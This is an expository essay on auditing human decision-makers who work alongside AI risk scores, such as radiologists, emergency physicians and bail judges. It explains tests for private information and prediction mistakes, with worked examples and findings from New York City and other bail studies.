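An invented example shows how much an audit can miss even when the overseer is honest, well calibrated and free to decide. A radiologist reads scans from patients, half of whom have a disease. After each scan, the radiologist's calibrated probability of disease is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9. The file records only "yes" for a probability above 0.5 and "no" for one below. The radiologist is right in 90% of the clear cases (0.1 or 0.9) and 60% of the doubtful ones (0.4 or 0.6), or 75% overall. An AI is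 also right 75% of the time, and its errors are independent of the radiologist's given the true diagnosis.

Suppose the auditor looks for the best way to combine the AI's answer with the recorded decision. A "yes" from either one makes the disease three times as likely as not. When both say yes, the odds are 9 to 1. When they disagree, the two answers cancel out and the odds are even. They agree on 62.5% of patients, so the best possible accuracy is

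0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75

This is no better than either one alone. But suppose the decision-maker could see the radiologist's actual belief. At a belief of 0.9, the odds of disease are 9 to 1, and a "no" from the AI only lowers them to 3 to 1, so the answer should still be yes. At 0.6, the odds are 3 to 2, and a "no" from the AI lowers them to 1 to 2, so the answer should be no. The best rule is to follow the radiologist in clear cases and the AI in doubtful ones. This rule is right for 90% of the patients in the clear half and 75% in the doubtful half, or 82.5% overall.

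| Information available | Best accuracy | Best quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 75% | 0.813 |
| The recorded decision | 75% | 0.813 |
| The AI's answer and the recorded decision | 75% | 0.850 |
| The AI's answer and the radiologist's belief | 82.5% | 0.869 |

With accuracy as the payoff, the agent-complementary information value of the recorded decision is zero. An auditor would report that the radiologist has no complementary information, although accuracy could improve by 7.5 percentage points. The more sensitive quadratic score (1 minus the average squared error) picks up about two thirds of the possible gain. ExpertTest would also detect the radiologist's knowledge, because among patients with the same AI answer, the radiologist would be right in 90% of discordant pairs. An auditor who ran both ExpertTest and the accuracy analysis might wrongly conclude that the radiologist's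 knowledge has no practical use.

The result doesn't depend on the AI and the radiologist being equally accurate, although the gap is largest when they are. If the AI is right 85% of the time, adding the recorded decision leaves accuracy at 85%, while adding the belief raises it to 87.5%.

The record also doesn't show that the radiologist is better informed than the AI. *Framing, Information, and Welfare* (Caplin and Martin, 2020) uses the term "revealed experiment" for how often people take each action in each state of the world. It compares these experiments by garbling because nobody can observe the information itself. The radiologist and the AI each said yes to 75% of patients with the disease and 25% of those without, so their revealed experiments are identical. But the radiologist's belief became only as good as the AI's answer when it was reduced to a yes or no. Before that, by Blackwell's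 theorem, it was at least as useful as the AI's answer for every payoff.

A "yes" doesn't reveal the person's exact belief because it is the best answer for every belief from 50% to 100%. More generally, a finite set of actions divides the possible beliefs into regions, each with one best action (Whitmeyer 2024, *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*). Arieli and Mueller-Frank (2017), in *Inferring beliefs from actions*, prove that for typical continuous payoffs the best action reveals the exact belief if and only if no action is isolated, meaning that every action has others arbitrarily close to it. A choice of drug dose on a continuous scale can meet this condition, unlike a choice between admitting and discharging a patient.

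### Knowledge that never reaches the decision

Overseers may also learn something and not act on it. In the group of 100 patients, the threshold was 25% and knowing about blood thinners could cut the total loss from 60 to 40. Suppose a physician asks every patient about blood thinners but admits only five of the 20 who take them, because the hospital discourages departures from the score. On average, half of those five have an adverse outcome, compared with 18% of the 95 who go home. The best use of these decisions cuts the loss only to 55, so the auditor sees a reduction of 5 when the physician's knowledge could have provided a reduction of 20.

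Physicians may have known more than their decisions show if they rarely depart from the AI's advice but those departures mostly turn out well. This pattern is only a hint, because a physician who asked just a quarter of the patients about blood thinners would leave the same record. Free-text notes about blood thinners in the files of patients who went home would be a clearer sign.

*Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of social conformity. Some people in the model never form a judgement of their own, some form one but are afraid to show it, some keep it private for other reasons, and some act on it. An analyst who sees only conduct, and doesn't know the underlying rates, can't tell which of the first three groups a conformist belongs to. An auditor faces the same problem with an overseer who always agrees with the AI.

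### Workload, liability and rules

On a crowded night, a physician may send home patients whom they would admit on a quiet one. If half of the 100 patients arrive when there are no free beds, the physician admits only the ten patients on blood thinners who come on quiet nights, and the decisions are worth 10 units instead of 20. A sign of this problem is an admission rate that falls when beds run out, although the patients are no less sick. An auditor who has data on free beds can look at the quiet nights alone, where the decisions are worth 10 units among 50 patients, which is the full rate of 20 per 100. To apply that rate to crowded nights, the auditor must assume that physicians still ask about blood thinners when they are busy.

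Fear of a lawsuit tends to push physicians the other way, towards admitting almost everyone. We can sometimes detect this from the admission rate alone. Only 20 of the 100 patients will have an adverse outcome. A physician with accurate beliefs who admits only patients with a risk of at least 25% can admit no more than 80, because 25% of 80 is 20. A physician who admits 90 must be using a lower threshold or have inaccurate beliefs. In *Revealed Information*, Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024) derive limits of this kind for more general problems, where an analyst knows how often a person takes each action but not how often each action coincides with each outcome.

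Rules can remove the choice. If a hospital requires physicians to admit everyone over 80, their decisions about those patients reveal nothing about what they know. In the data, the admission rate jumps at age 80 and hardly varies above it. The auditor should exclude these patients rather than count them as evidence that physicians had nothing to add.

### People with different thresholds

Combining the records of several overseers can hide knowledge that each record would show separately. Suppose two radiologists both have the four beliefs from the earlier example, but one recommends treatment when the probability of disease is above 25% and the other when it is above 75%. Together they recommend treatment for half of all patients. Of those patients, 70% have the disease, compared with 30% of the rest.

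An auditor who pools the two radiologists' decisions can do no better than always following the AI, which is right 75% of the time, so the radiologists seem to add nothing. An auditor who knows which radiologist read each scan can reach an accuracy of 78.75%. When the first radiologist recommends against treatment, the probability of disease is only 10%, low enough to outweigh a "yes" from the AI. When the second recommends treatment, the probability is 90%, high enough to outweigh a "no".

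One sign that people use different thresholds is that they make the same recommendation at very different rates on similar cases. For example, one radiologist recommends treatment for 75% of patients, of whom 63% have the disease, while another recommends it for 25%, of whom 90% have the disease. Differences in skill can also produce different rates, so the rates alone don't show that the thresholds differ. Analysing each person separately avoids mixing people with different thresholds but leaves fewer cases for each estimate, and a hospital with 40 physicians may have too few cases per physician to detect anything.

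### Decisions that are reliably wrong

In all these examples the overseer understood what they had noticed. Now suppose 40 of the 100 patients are visibly anxious and the other 60 are calm. Four of the anxious patients will have an adverse outcome (10%), as will 16 of the calm ones (27%). A physician takes anxiety as a sign of danger, admits the anxious patients and sends the calm ones home. This leads to 36 needless admissions and 16 missed cases, for a loss of 84. Sending everyone home would have led to a loss of 60.

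The decisions still carry information, since the auditor can tell from them which patients were calm. Doing the opposite of what the physician did would reduce the loss to 56. The decisions therefore have a positive value under Guo and colleagues' benchmark, but this does not show that the physician has good judgement.

An auditor can easily spot this problem by checking the direction of the relationship. Admitted patients have a lower risk than discharged ones, so the physician is misreading something unless admission itself prevented the adverse outcomes. With enough data, ExpertTest would give a τ near 1, because swapping the physician's decisions would usually remove mistakes. An auditor who looked only for a small τ would therefore find no sign of private information here.

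A hospital could in principle reverse the physician's decisions, but the physician would soon notice and change their behaviour, and the signal would be lost. It makes more sense to record whether patients are anxious and tell the physician what the data show.

### Asking for more than a yes or no

The most direct way to learn what someone believes is to ask for a probability and reward the report with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which an honest report has a better expected score than any other. Guo and colleagues show that one can rewrite any payoff as a proper scoring rule. The rewritten rule may not be strictly proper, though. In their biopsy example, a biopsy earns 1 point if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it earns half a point. Under the rewritten rule, the physician reports a probability and receives the payoff from the better action at that probability.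 A physician who believes the probability is 90% does no worse by reporting 60%, since both reports lead to a biopsy. Under the quadratic rule, which is strictly proper, the same misreport raises the expected penalty by 0.09.

The quadratic rule needs an outcome to compare with each forecast. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, considers this problem for a decision-maker and a rival adviser, such as a government and the opposition, when the public sees only the results of the government's choices. If both must forecast the result of the chosen option, the better-informed one will have the smaller average squared error in the long run.

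Judging the two sides by their choices alone can encourage bad choices. When both choose at the same time, Babichenko finds a way to score their choices that identifies the better-informed side. But a government that cares only about winning this contest will choose the best option least often. If two options are worth 1 and 3 on average, it picks the one worth 3 only a quarter of the time and gets an average of 1.5, half of what it would get by always picking the better option. With two options, no test that averages a fixed score over all decisions can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half of the best possible result.

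One way round this is to test only the square-numbered decisions (the 1st, 4th, 9th, 16th and so on), which make up 100 of the first 10,000, and reward good results on the rest. Hospitals could likewise ask for probabilities in a random sample of cases, which would also limit the extra work.

Paying for accuracy can change what people know. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, study people who would need effort to find out how much they value a new product. They propose having participants first bet on the average answer, with rewards large enough to make learning about the product worthwhile. Market researchers want this learning, but it can be a problem in an audit, because a physician who earns a bonus for accurate forecasts may ask about blood thinners only in the cases that carry a bonus. The audit would then measure what physicians can find out when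 they try, which may be more than they know on an ordinary shift.

It takes less effort to have overseers mark each decision as "sure" or "unsure". In the example with four beliefs, this would recover all 7.5 percentage points, because it separates the clear cases from the doubtful ones. In practice, people differ in what they mean by "sure". The auditor can correct for that by using the outcome rate for each person's answers, but this again requires enough cases per person.

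Written reasons can show what the private information was. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on students' features, advisers' actions and later outcomes can't by themselves establish that college advisers target their help expertly. They therefore also read the advisers' logs of their conversations with students. In a hospital, a note that a patient takes blood thinners would let the auditor check directly whether the physician used that fact, and the hospital could add blood thinner use to the recorded features. But writing takes time, and people may give reasons that justify a decision without having led to it. Physicians who worry about lawsuits may also prefer not to write down their doubts.

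### Varying the stakes

If overseers can answer only yes or no, an auditor can still learn more by varying the payoffs for each answer. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns each scan one of three sets of payoffs, which give the radiologist with four beliefs a threshold of 25%, 50% or 75%.

| Threshold | Share of patients with a "yes" | Share of those who have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 63.3% |
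| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 25% | 90% |

For every 100 patients, raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removes 25 from the "yes" group and lowers the number in that group with the disease from 47.5 to 37.5. Ten of the 25 removed patients therefore have the disease, a risk of 40%. The same calculation for the next increase in the threshold gives 60%. The auditor now knows that the radiologist can separate patients into four groups with risks of 10%, 40%, 60% and 90%, and can calculate that combining these beliefs with the AI would give an accuracy of 82.5%. To achieve that accuracy, the hospital would still have to ask the radiologist how sure they are about each patient.

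Lu (2015) proves in *Random Choice and Private Information* that yes-or-no choices can reveal a person's whole distribution of beliefs in this way, even without outcome data, if the analyst varies the payoff of the alternative finely enough. Someone who knows nothing about individual patients will switch from "yes" to "no" for all of them at the same threshold, whereas a well-informed person will switch much earlier for some patients than for others. The proof assumes that the person has the same information at every payoff and that everyone in a group has the same tastes, so different personal thresholds would undermine this method too.

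Adding a third option can have much the same effect as changing the payoffs. *Revealed Bayesian Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) gives an example in which a person has to say which of two equally likely states is true. They choose each state half the time and are right 80% of the time. The analyst then adds a safe option with a middling prize. The person now chooses the first state only a quarter of the time, but is always right when they do. If their information has not changed, the analyst can infer that they had been certain in half of the cases where they originally chose the first state, and that their belief in it averaged 60% in the other half, which together give the original 80%. For an emergency physician, the third option might be to keep a patient under observation for 12 hours.

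The weak point is the assumption that the person's information stays the same. In experiments by Caplin and Dean, people could learn more by paying closer attention, and they did so when the rewards were higher. If a radiologist looks harder at scans with higher stakes, the three rows of the table describe three different states of knowledge, and the auditor can't subtract one from another. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) show in *Rationalizable learning* that the more an analyst assumes about how people learn, the more precisely the analyst can infer what they learned from their choices.

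Hospitals can't change how much harm a missed disease does. They can try to shift radiologists' decision threshold by changing bonuses or asking them to reread old scans under different instructions, but radiologists may read old scans less carefully than those of patients waiting for an answer. Natural changes in the threshold can help instead. If a bed shortage leads physicians to admit only the patients they are most worried about, comparing crowded and quiet nights shows how strongly they distinguish between patients, provided that similar patients arrive on both and physicians have time to ask the same questions.

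## Separating knowledge from preferences and mistakes

Suppose a judge releases a defendant whom a risk model rates as likely to miss her court date. The judge may have learned in the courtroom that the defendant's sister will drive her to the hearing. The judge may instead accept the model's estimate but think detention would do more harm than a missed hearing, or may have underestimated the risk. A single decision can't show which explanation is right. ExpertTest can show that a judge's decisions reflect knowledge beyond the recorded features, but not whether the judge uses those features sensibly.

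Economists approach this problem through revealed preference. Using this approach, the auditor checks whether any combination of preferences and knowledge would make the judge's decisions sensible. If none would, the judge has made a mistake.

### Switching every decision of one kind

The method began with data in which the analyst knows how often a person takes each action in each state of the world. For an audit, this means knowing the share of cases π(d, y) with each combination of decision d and outcome y. Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, show that such choices fit a person with accurate beliefs who maximises their expected payoff only if switching wholesale from one action to another would never have raised that payoff. For every decision d that the person makes, and every alternative d′,

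Σ_y π(d, y) × [S(d, y) − S(d′, y)] ≥ 0

Under the condition called "no improving action switches", a person could not have done better by replacing every instance of one action with another. It works because people should understand how good their own reasons are. If a physician would have done better by admitting every patient they sent home, then their reasons for sending those patients home were poor.

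For a yes-or-no decision, the condition requires the risk to be at least the threshold t among admitted patients and at most t among discharged patients. The physician who asked about blood thinners meets it with a threshold of 25%, because the risk was 50% among the admitted and 12.5% among the discharged. The physician who admitted anxious patients does not meet it at any threshold, because the admitted had a lower risk than the discharged.

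Conversely, if the condition is met, the auditor can always construct private information that explains the choices, namely a signal that recommends exactly what the person did. The test can therefore pass someone who used their information poorly. For example, the physician who admitted the patients on blood thinners and a random half of the others made poor use of what they knew, but only just meets the condition because the same decisions would have been reasonable for someone who knew less.

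Choices can also fail the condition without being backwards. In an example based on one in the 2011 version by Caplin and Martin, a prize is in the left-hand box 80% of the time, but a person picks each box equally often, wherever the prize is. Whichever box they pick, the prize is in the left one 80% of the time. Only someone who doesn't care about the prize would choose like this. In Caplin and Martin's experiments, participants made many mistakes but always met the condition, so frequent errors don't by themselves show that someone is using their information badly.

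Caplin and Dean add a condition for people who choose how much to learn. When an analyst observes the same person under several sets of stakes, swapping what the person learned under one set for what they learned under another shouldn't raise their total payoff. A radiologist who reads low-stakes scans more carefully than equally difficult high-stakes ones would fail this condition. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, derive a single condition for people who can redirect their attention but not increase it.

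### Groups that share a threshold

These conditions require outcomes for every decision, but bail records have selective labels. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) adapts the approach to such cases. D = 1 now means release, and Y = 1 means the defendant would fail to appear if released.

The model divides the recorded features X into two parts. X₀ contains features that may affect the judge's preferences, such as the defendant's age if the judge prefers to be lenient with young people. X₁ contains features that affect only the judge's estimate of the risk, such as past missed court dates. The judge also has private information U, which the model leaves almost unrestricted.

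A judge's choices are consistent with the model if some payoff S(D, Y; X₀) and some private information U satisfy three requirements.

1. Given X and U, the judge always makes the decision with the highest expected payoff.
2. The decision reflects only X and U, so that Y ⊥ D | (X, U).
3. The model reproduces the recorded release rates and the failure rates among released defendants. The failure rates it assumes for detained defendants lie within limits that the auditor has set.

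If no payoff and private information do this, Rambachan calls the judge's errors "systematic prediction mistakes". The main theorem covers payoffs in which releasing someone who fails to appear has a cost c_F, detaining someone who would have appeared has a cost c_N, and correct decisions cost nothing. By the same threshold formula as for physicians, the judge should release anyone whose risk is below

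t = c_N / (c_N + c_F)

Both costs can depend on X₀, so the threshold can differ between young and old defendants. But it must be the same for two defendants who differ only in X₁.

Let r₁(x₀, x₁) be the failure rate among released defendants with those features, and r̄₀(x₀, x₁) the highest failure rate that the auditor's limits allow for the detained ones. The choices are consistent with the model if and only if, for every x₀,

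max over x₁ of r₁(x₀, x₁) ≤ min over x₁ of r̄₀(x₀, x₁)

Among people who are alike in everything that may affect the judge's preferences, no released group can have a higher failure rate than the highest possible rate of any detained group.

The reasoning is similar to that for the physicians. If the judge releases people whose risk is below t and detains those whose risk is above it, the average risk is at most t in every released group and at least t in every detained group. The highest possible rate for a detained group can't be lower than its actual rate, so it is also at least t. Conversely, if the inequality holds, the auditor can choose a threshold between the two sides and construct a private signal that would make each of the judge's decisions consistent with that threshold.

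Suppose a judge sees defendants of the same race and age, some with a poor record of attending court and others with a clean one. Among the released defendants with a poor record, 40% failed to appear. The auditor can establish that at most 25% of the detained defendants with a clean record would have failed to appear. The judge's threshold would have to be at least 40% to explain the releases and at most 25% to explain the detentions, which is impossible.

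Private information can't justify these choices, because the two rates already include its effects. The judge may have had good reasons for particular choices, but the defendants released still failed more often than those detained would have. If the judge had swapped ten released defendants for ten detained ones, both chosen at random, the expected number of failures among the ten released would have fallen from 4 to at most 2.5.

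Now suppose the test shows only that at most 45% of the detained defendants would have missed court. Any threshold from 40% to 45% fits, which would mean the judge regards a missed court date as about 1.2 to 1.5 times as bad as a needless detention. Perhaps the judge heard that some defendants with clean records were planning to leave the state. But if only 10% of the detained defendants would have missed court, the judge was badly wrong, and the test can't detect the mistake.

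### When any choices can be explained

The test can detect mistakes only if the auditor assumes limits on both the judge's preferences and the missing outcomes. Rambachan proves that dropping either assumption can make mistakes impossible to identify.

If every recorded feature may affect preferences, each group of defendants with the same recorded features can have its own threshold. The judge in the example could use 40% for people with a poor record and 25% for those with a clean one, and the contradiction would disappear. The auditor could then rule out choices only when a released group fails more often than detained people with the same features possibly could. If the auditor's limits always allow the detained people's failure rate to be at least as high as the released group's, the auditor can't rule out any choices.

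The other problem arises if the auditor has no information about detained defendants. All of them might have failed to appear if released, so r̄₀ is 100% in every group and the inequality always holds. The judge could have had perfect private information about everyone in detention.

Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so an auditor can use the outcomes of people released by lenient judges to limit what the missing outcomes could be for people detained by stricter ones. The restriction on preferences is harder to check. Rambachan suggests that an auditor can follow earlier research, rely on legal or social norms about what should matter to a judge, or repeat the test with different features in X₀. Norms describe how judges should decide, which may differ from how they do decide, so a judge who fails a test based on them may have broken a norm rather than misjudged a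 risk.

Preferences can also depend on things nobody recorded. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give the example of family circumstances. Suppose the released defendants with a poor record were mostly single parents. They were more likely to miss a hearing because of their children, but detaining them would also have done more harm. A judge might knowingly accept a 40% risk for them and only a 25% risk for others. The test would count this as a mistake about risk, even though the judge had estimated every risk correctly. A rejection therefore means that either the judge's predictions or the auditor's assumptions are wrong.

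### Judges in New York City

Rambachan applied the test to bail decisions in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. The analysis covers the 25 judges with the most cases, who together heard 243,118 cases and released 73.6% of the defendants. Rambachan trained a model on other judges' cases and used it to sort defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, because grouping them by every recorded feature would have left about four cases per group. The test then compares released defendants in the riskier five bands with detained defendants in the safer five.

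The next table shows the share of the 25 judges whose choices fail the test under four assumptions about what may affect their preferences. The last column allows for some of the 25 tests rejecting by chance.

| What may affect preferences | Judges who fail, each tested at the 5% level | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded features | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
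| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The lowest corrected figure, 20%, equals five of the city's 25 busiest judges. Rambachan's published article also reports that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes, although it refers to "misconduct risk" where the 2022 version refers to failure to appear. The 20% figure is a minimum for those 25 judges, and the city's other judges may differ.

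The rise to 32% in the last row is odd, because letting more features affect preferences should only make choices easier to explain. It probably occurred because the model and the risk bands also changed with the assumption, which affects how many mistakes the test can detect.

Judges might also worry about new crimes, even though under New York's rules they were supposed to consider only failure to appear. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as a failure, at least 64% of the judges failed the test. When they allowed judges to weigh missed dates, non-violent crimes and violent crimes separately, the figure was again at least 20%.

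The judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk. If the true risk is 80% in one group and 20% in another, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, a 16-fold difference. A judge who puts the risks at 67% and 33% sees odds of 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, only a fourfold difference. Rambachan divides the perceived difference by the true one, which here gives 4/16, or 0.25. Any value below 1 means the judge underreacts. Rambachan compared the riskiest band with the safest, and wherever the data were informative, the whole confidence interval was below 1. This result also depends on the assumption about preferences. A judge who accepts more risk from defendants with poor records would look the same as one who underestimates their risk.

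For every judge who failed, the largest violation involved the two safest or two riskiest bands, and most of these violations concerned black defendants. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the six middle bands, every judge passed. The test might have found mistakes there too with better information about the detained defendants, but the clear mistakes were in cases that a model can easily identify as safe or risky.

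Rambachan then compared these judges with two forms of automation. Under full automation, an algorithm decides every case. Under partial automation, it decides only the cases in the two safest and two riskiest bands, and the judge's original decisions stand in the rest. The comparison adds up the harm from missed court dates and needless detentions. It uses a pessimistic estimate for both the judge and the algorithm because nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

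Partial automation did at least as well as the judges however the two errors were weighted, and up to 20% better. Full automation usually did better than the judges too, but when a needless detention was between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date, it did no better or did worse, by up to 25% in some settings. With those weights, the algorithm's thresholds for release would be between 23% and 44%.

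Full automation corrects mistakes about very safe and very risky defendants and replaces the judge's preferences with the policymaker's, but it also discards whatever the judge knew privately. Rambachan suggests that the last of these effects may explain the losses, since they arose at costs where the algorithm and the judges released similar shares of defendants. Judges who passed the test could also do better than the algorithm at some costs. This is some evidence that judges have useful private information, but it isn't conclusive because the pessimistic estimates for the judge and the algorithm can rest on different assumptions about the detained defendants. The one with the lower estimate might still do better.

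The calculations also assume that courts always follow the algorithm, but judges normally make the final decision. New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether the results still apply.

### Evidence of knowledge and evidence of mistakes

ExpertTest's null hypothesis is that the overseer's decisions add no information about the outcome beyond the recorded features, so a rejection is evidence that the overseer has and uses private information. The null hypothesis of Rambachan's test is that some combination of private information and preferences could explain the choices. Rejecting it is evidence of a mistake, but the overseer may still know a great deal.

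Four hypothetical physicians show how the results can combine. Each sees 200 patients. Of the 100 with reassuring features, 10 will have an adverse outcome, and of the 100 with worrying features, 60 will. The auditor knows every outcome and assumes that each physician applies a single threshold to all 200 of their patients.

| What the physician does | Reassuring features: risk if admitted / if discharged | Worrying features: risk if admitted / if discharged | Do decisions add information to X? | Thresholds that fit |
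|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the features alone | nobody admitted / 10% | 60% / nobody discharged | No | 10% to 60% |
| Asks about blood thinners and weighs everything well | 45% / 1% | 73% / 20% | Yes | 20% to 45% |
| Asks about blood thinners but neglects the features | 30% / 5% | 75% / 38% | Yes | None |
| Admits a random half of each group | 10% / 10% | 60% / 60% | No | None |

With enough patients, ExpertTest would reject its null hypothesis for the two physicians who ask about blood thinners. Rambachan's test would reject its own null hypothesis for the physician who neglects the features and the one who decides at random.

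If neither test rejects, the auditor has found no sign of extra knowledge or mistakes. A formula could reproduce the decisions of the physician who follows the features. But the physician may still have unused knowledge, and either test can miss an effect when data are scarce.

The case for leaving an overseer some discretion is strongest when only ExpertTest rejects. The physician who weighs everything well has useful knowledge, and a threshold between 20% and 45% would explain all their choices. A hospital that wanted a threshold of 10% might still object, but to the physician's priorities rather than their judgement. Passing Rambachan's test means only that some explanation exists, so the hospital can't assume that the physician makes the best use of what they know.

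When both tests reject, the overseer has something to contribute but also makes avoidable errors. The third physician discharges 40 patients with worrying features, of whom 15 have an adverse outcome, and admits 20 with reassuring features, of whom 6 do. Reversing the decision for ten patients in each group would on average prevent 3.75 missed cases and create 3 new ones, without using more beds. Replacing this physician with a formula would fix the error but lose the information about blood thinners. It would be better to show the physician the risk for patients with the same features, or to combine the physician's decisions with a model.

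The case for automation is strongest when only Rambachan's test rejects. The physician who admits patients at random fits this pattern, adding no information to the features and ignoring what they show. Before replacing a real overseer who fits it, an auditor should check that ExpertTest had enough discordant pairs to detect knowledge and that the same threshold is appropriate for both groups.

An auditor can't run both tests directly on the New York data, because ExpertTest requires the outcomes that detained defendants would have had if released. The bail results therefore identify mistakes more clearly than they identify knowledge.

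### Pooling judges, modelling skill and counting decisions

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the New York data to compare the judges' decisions with those of an algorithm trained to predict defendants' behaviour. In one simulation, the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduced detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

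These results suggest that a different way of deciding could do better, but they don't show that any particular judge made mistakes. As Rambachan points out, a comparison that pools all judges can show this only if the judges share the same preferences and private information, and if their preferences don't depend on the defendant's features. Suppose a lenient judge detains only people whose risk of failing is above 50%, and so releases some who fail 40% of the time. A strict judge detains anyone whose risk is above 20%, including some who would have failed 25% of the time. Both judges are consistent, but their combined record looks like that of a single judge who ranks defendants wrongly. Rambachan avoids this problem by testing each judge separately.

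In the 2017 version of their study, Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, much as psychologists had built models of clinicians. They concluded that judges treat noise as signal. This fits Rambachan's finding of underreaction, since a judge who gives weight to an irrelevant impression responds less to the defendant's record. As with the clinicians, some of what the algorithm leaves out may still be the judges' knowledge.

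With stronger assumptions, an auditor can estimate how much overseers know, as well as whether they make mistakes. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied radiologists who checked chest X-rays from similar groups of patients for pneumonia. They separated each radiologist's skill (how accurately the radiologist perceives a patient's condition) from the radiologist's threshold for diagnosing pneumonia.

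Diagnosis rates and missed cases can together reveal differences in skill. In an invented example, two radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients. One diagnoses 100 with pneumonia and misses 20 cases, while the other diagnoses 150 and misses 30. If they were equally skilled and differed only in their threshold for diagnosing pneumonia, the second radiologist should have missed fewer cases than the first. The second missed more, and is therefore probably less skilled.

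Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimated that differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. They also found that less skilled radiologists had good reason to diagnose more readily, because they were less sure which patients were healthy and a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. An auditor who ignored skill would mistake this caution for a difference in values. But the estimates depend on a specific model of how radiologists perceive illness. Rambachan's method doesn't assume a specific model of private information, so it reveals less about how much each overseer has.

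The limits that Doval and colleagues derive from action frequencies also apply when an auditor sees only how often a judge grants bail. If we treat the 25 New York judges as one judge with a threshold of 25%, everyone detained must have had at least a 25% risk of failing to appear, and everyone released at most a 25% risk. The judges released 73.6% of defendants, so the share of all defendants who would have failed to appear if released could be anywhere from about 7% to 45%. Knowing that 14.6% of the released defendants failed to appear narrows this range to between 17% and 37%.

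If the auditor doesn't know the threshold or the overall risk, they can't rule anything out from the release rate alone. Doval and colleagues note that there is always some prior belief and set of payoffs that would leave a person indifferent between the actions they take. A judge who is indifferent between releasing and detaining could release any share of defendants without knowing anything about them individually.

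## When the decision hides or changes the outcome

Limits on the missing outcomes, like those Rambachan used for New York's judges, can expose some mistakes but are often too wide to show whether a judge's overrides do more good than harm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the missing outcomes instead. It covers 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020, in which 62 judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation before deciding.

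The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges, and recommends detention for roughly the riskiest 16% of defendants. The judges released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing, so they overrode 18% of its recommendations overall. The outcome is misconduct, meaning a released defendant misses a court date or is arrested again before the case ends.

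### Holding the release rate fixed

A judge may override the algorithm without disagreeing about anyone's risk. If the algorithm would release 84% of defendants and the judge thinks 90% should go free, the judge will override it even while ranking defendants exactly as it does. Angelova and colleagues therefore move the algorithm's cut-off until it would release the same share of defendants as the judge, and then compare the misconduct rates. Write D = 1 for release, Y = 1 for someone who would commit misconduct if released, and A for the risk score. The gap for one judge is

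Δ = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1) − Pr(Y = 1 | A ≤ s)

where s is the cut-off that matches the judge's release rate. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in how many people to release has a Δ of zero. If Δ is negative, the judge chose better than the algorithm. Both release the same number of people, so the whole gap comes from the defendants about whom they disagree.

Court records contain the first probability but not the second, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained.

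### Estimating what detained people would have done

Judges in this city work in rotating shifts, and people arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. The people one judge detains should therefore resemble some of those a more lenient judge releases.

Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants with scores at or below some cut-off. The stricter judge releases 800, and 12% of those released (96 people) commit misconduct. The more lenient judge releases 900, and 13% (117 people) do. A straight line through these two rates reaches 14% when everyone is released, so an auditor would estimate that 140 of the 1,000 would commit misconduct, including 23 of the 100 whom the lenient judge detained. Without assuming a straight line, the auditor could say only that the total is between 117 and 217.

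Angelova and colleagues fit such a line through the results of all 62 judges for each of nine cut-offs. They estimate a misconduct rate of 13.0% if the algorithm released the safest 79.9% of defendants, and 13.8% if it released the safest 84.5%. For a judge who releases 83%, the matching rate is about 13.5%, between these two estimates. If 16% of the people this judge releases commit misconduct, Δ is 2.5 percentage points. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judge's 830 releases lead to about 133 cases of misconduct, compared with about 112 if the algorithm chose the 830.

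The method requires the average relationship between release rates and misconduct to continue along the same line up to a 100% release rate, but judges don't have to agree on who is riskier.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than under the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that the other 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 2.4 points and the 69% are from the 2023 working paper. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 keeps the main findings. In its abstract, they report the same 90% and 10%, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

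The 90% figure is adjusted for noise in the measurements. Only 76% of the judges had a measured misconduct rate above the algorithm's, but chance will make some judges who are slightly worse than the algorithm look slightly better. The adjustment assumes that the true gaps between the judges and the algorithm follow a normal distribution. The remaining 10% would be about six judges, and the data are too noisy to identify them reliably.

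This result holds up well under other methods. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the estimates for low cut-offs need little extrapolation. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, between 87% and 90% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without the line, assuming the best or worst about every detained defendant would have put that share anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more sophisticated algorithm using the same inputs beat 95% of the judges.

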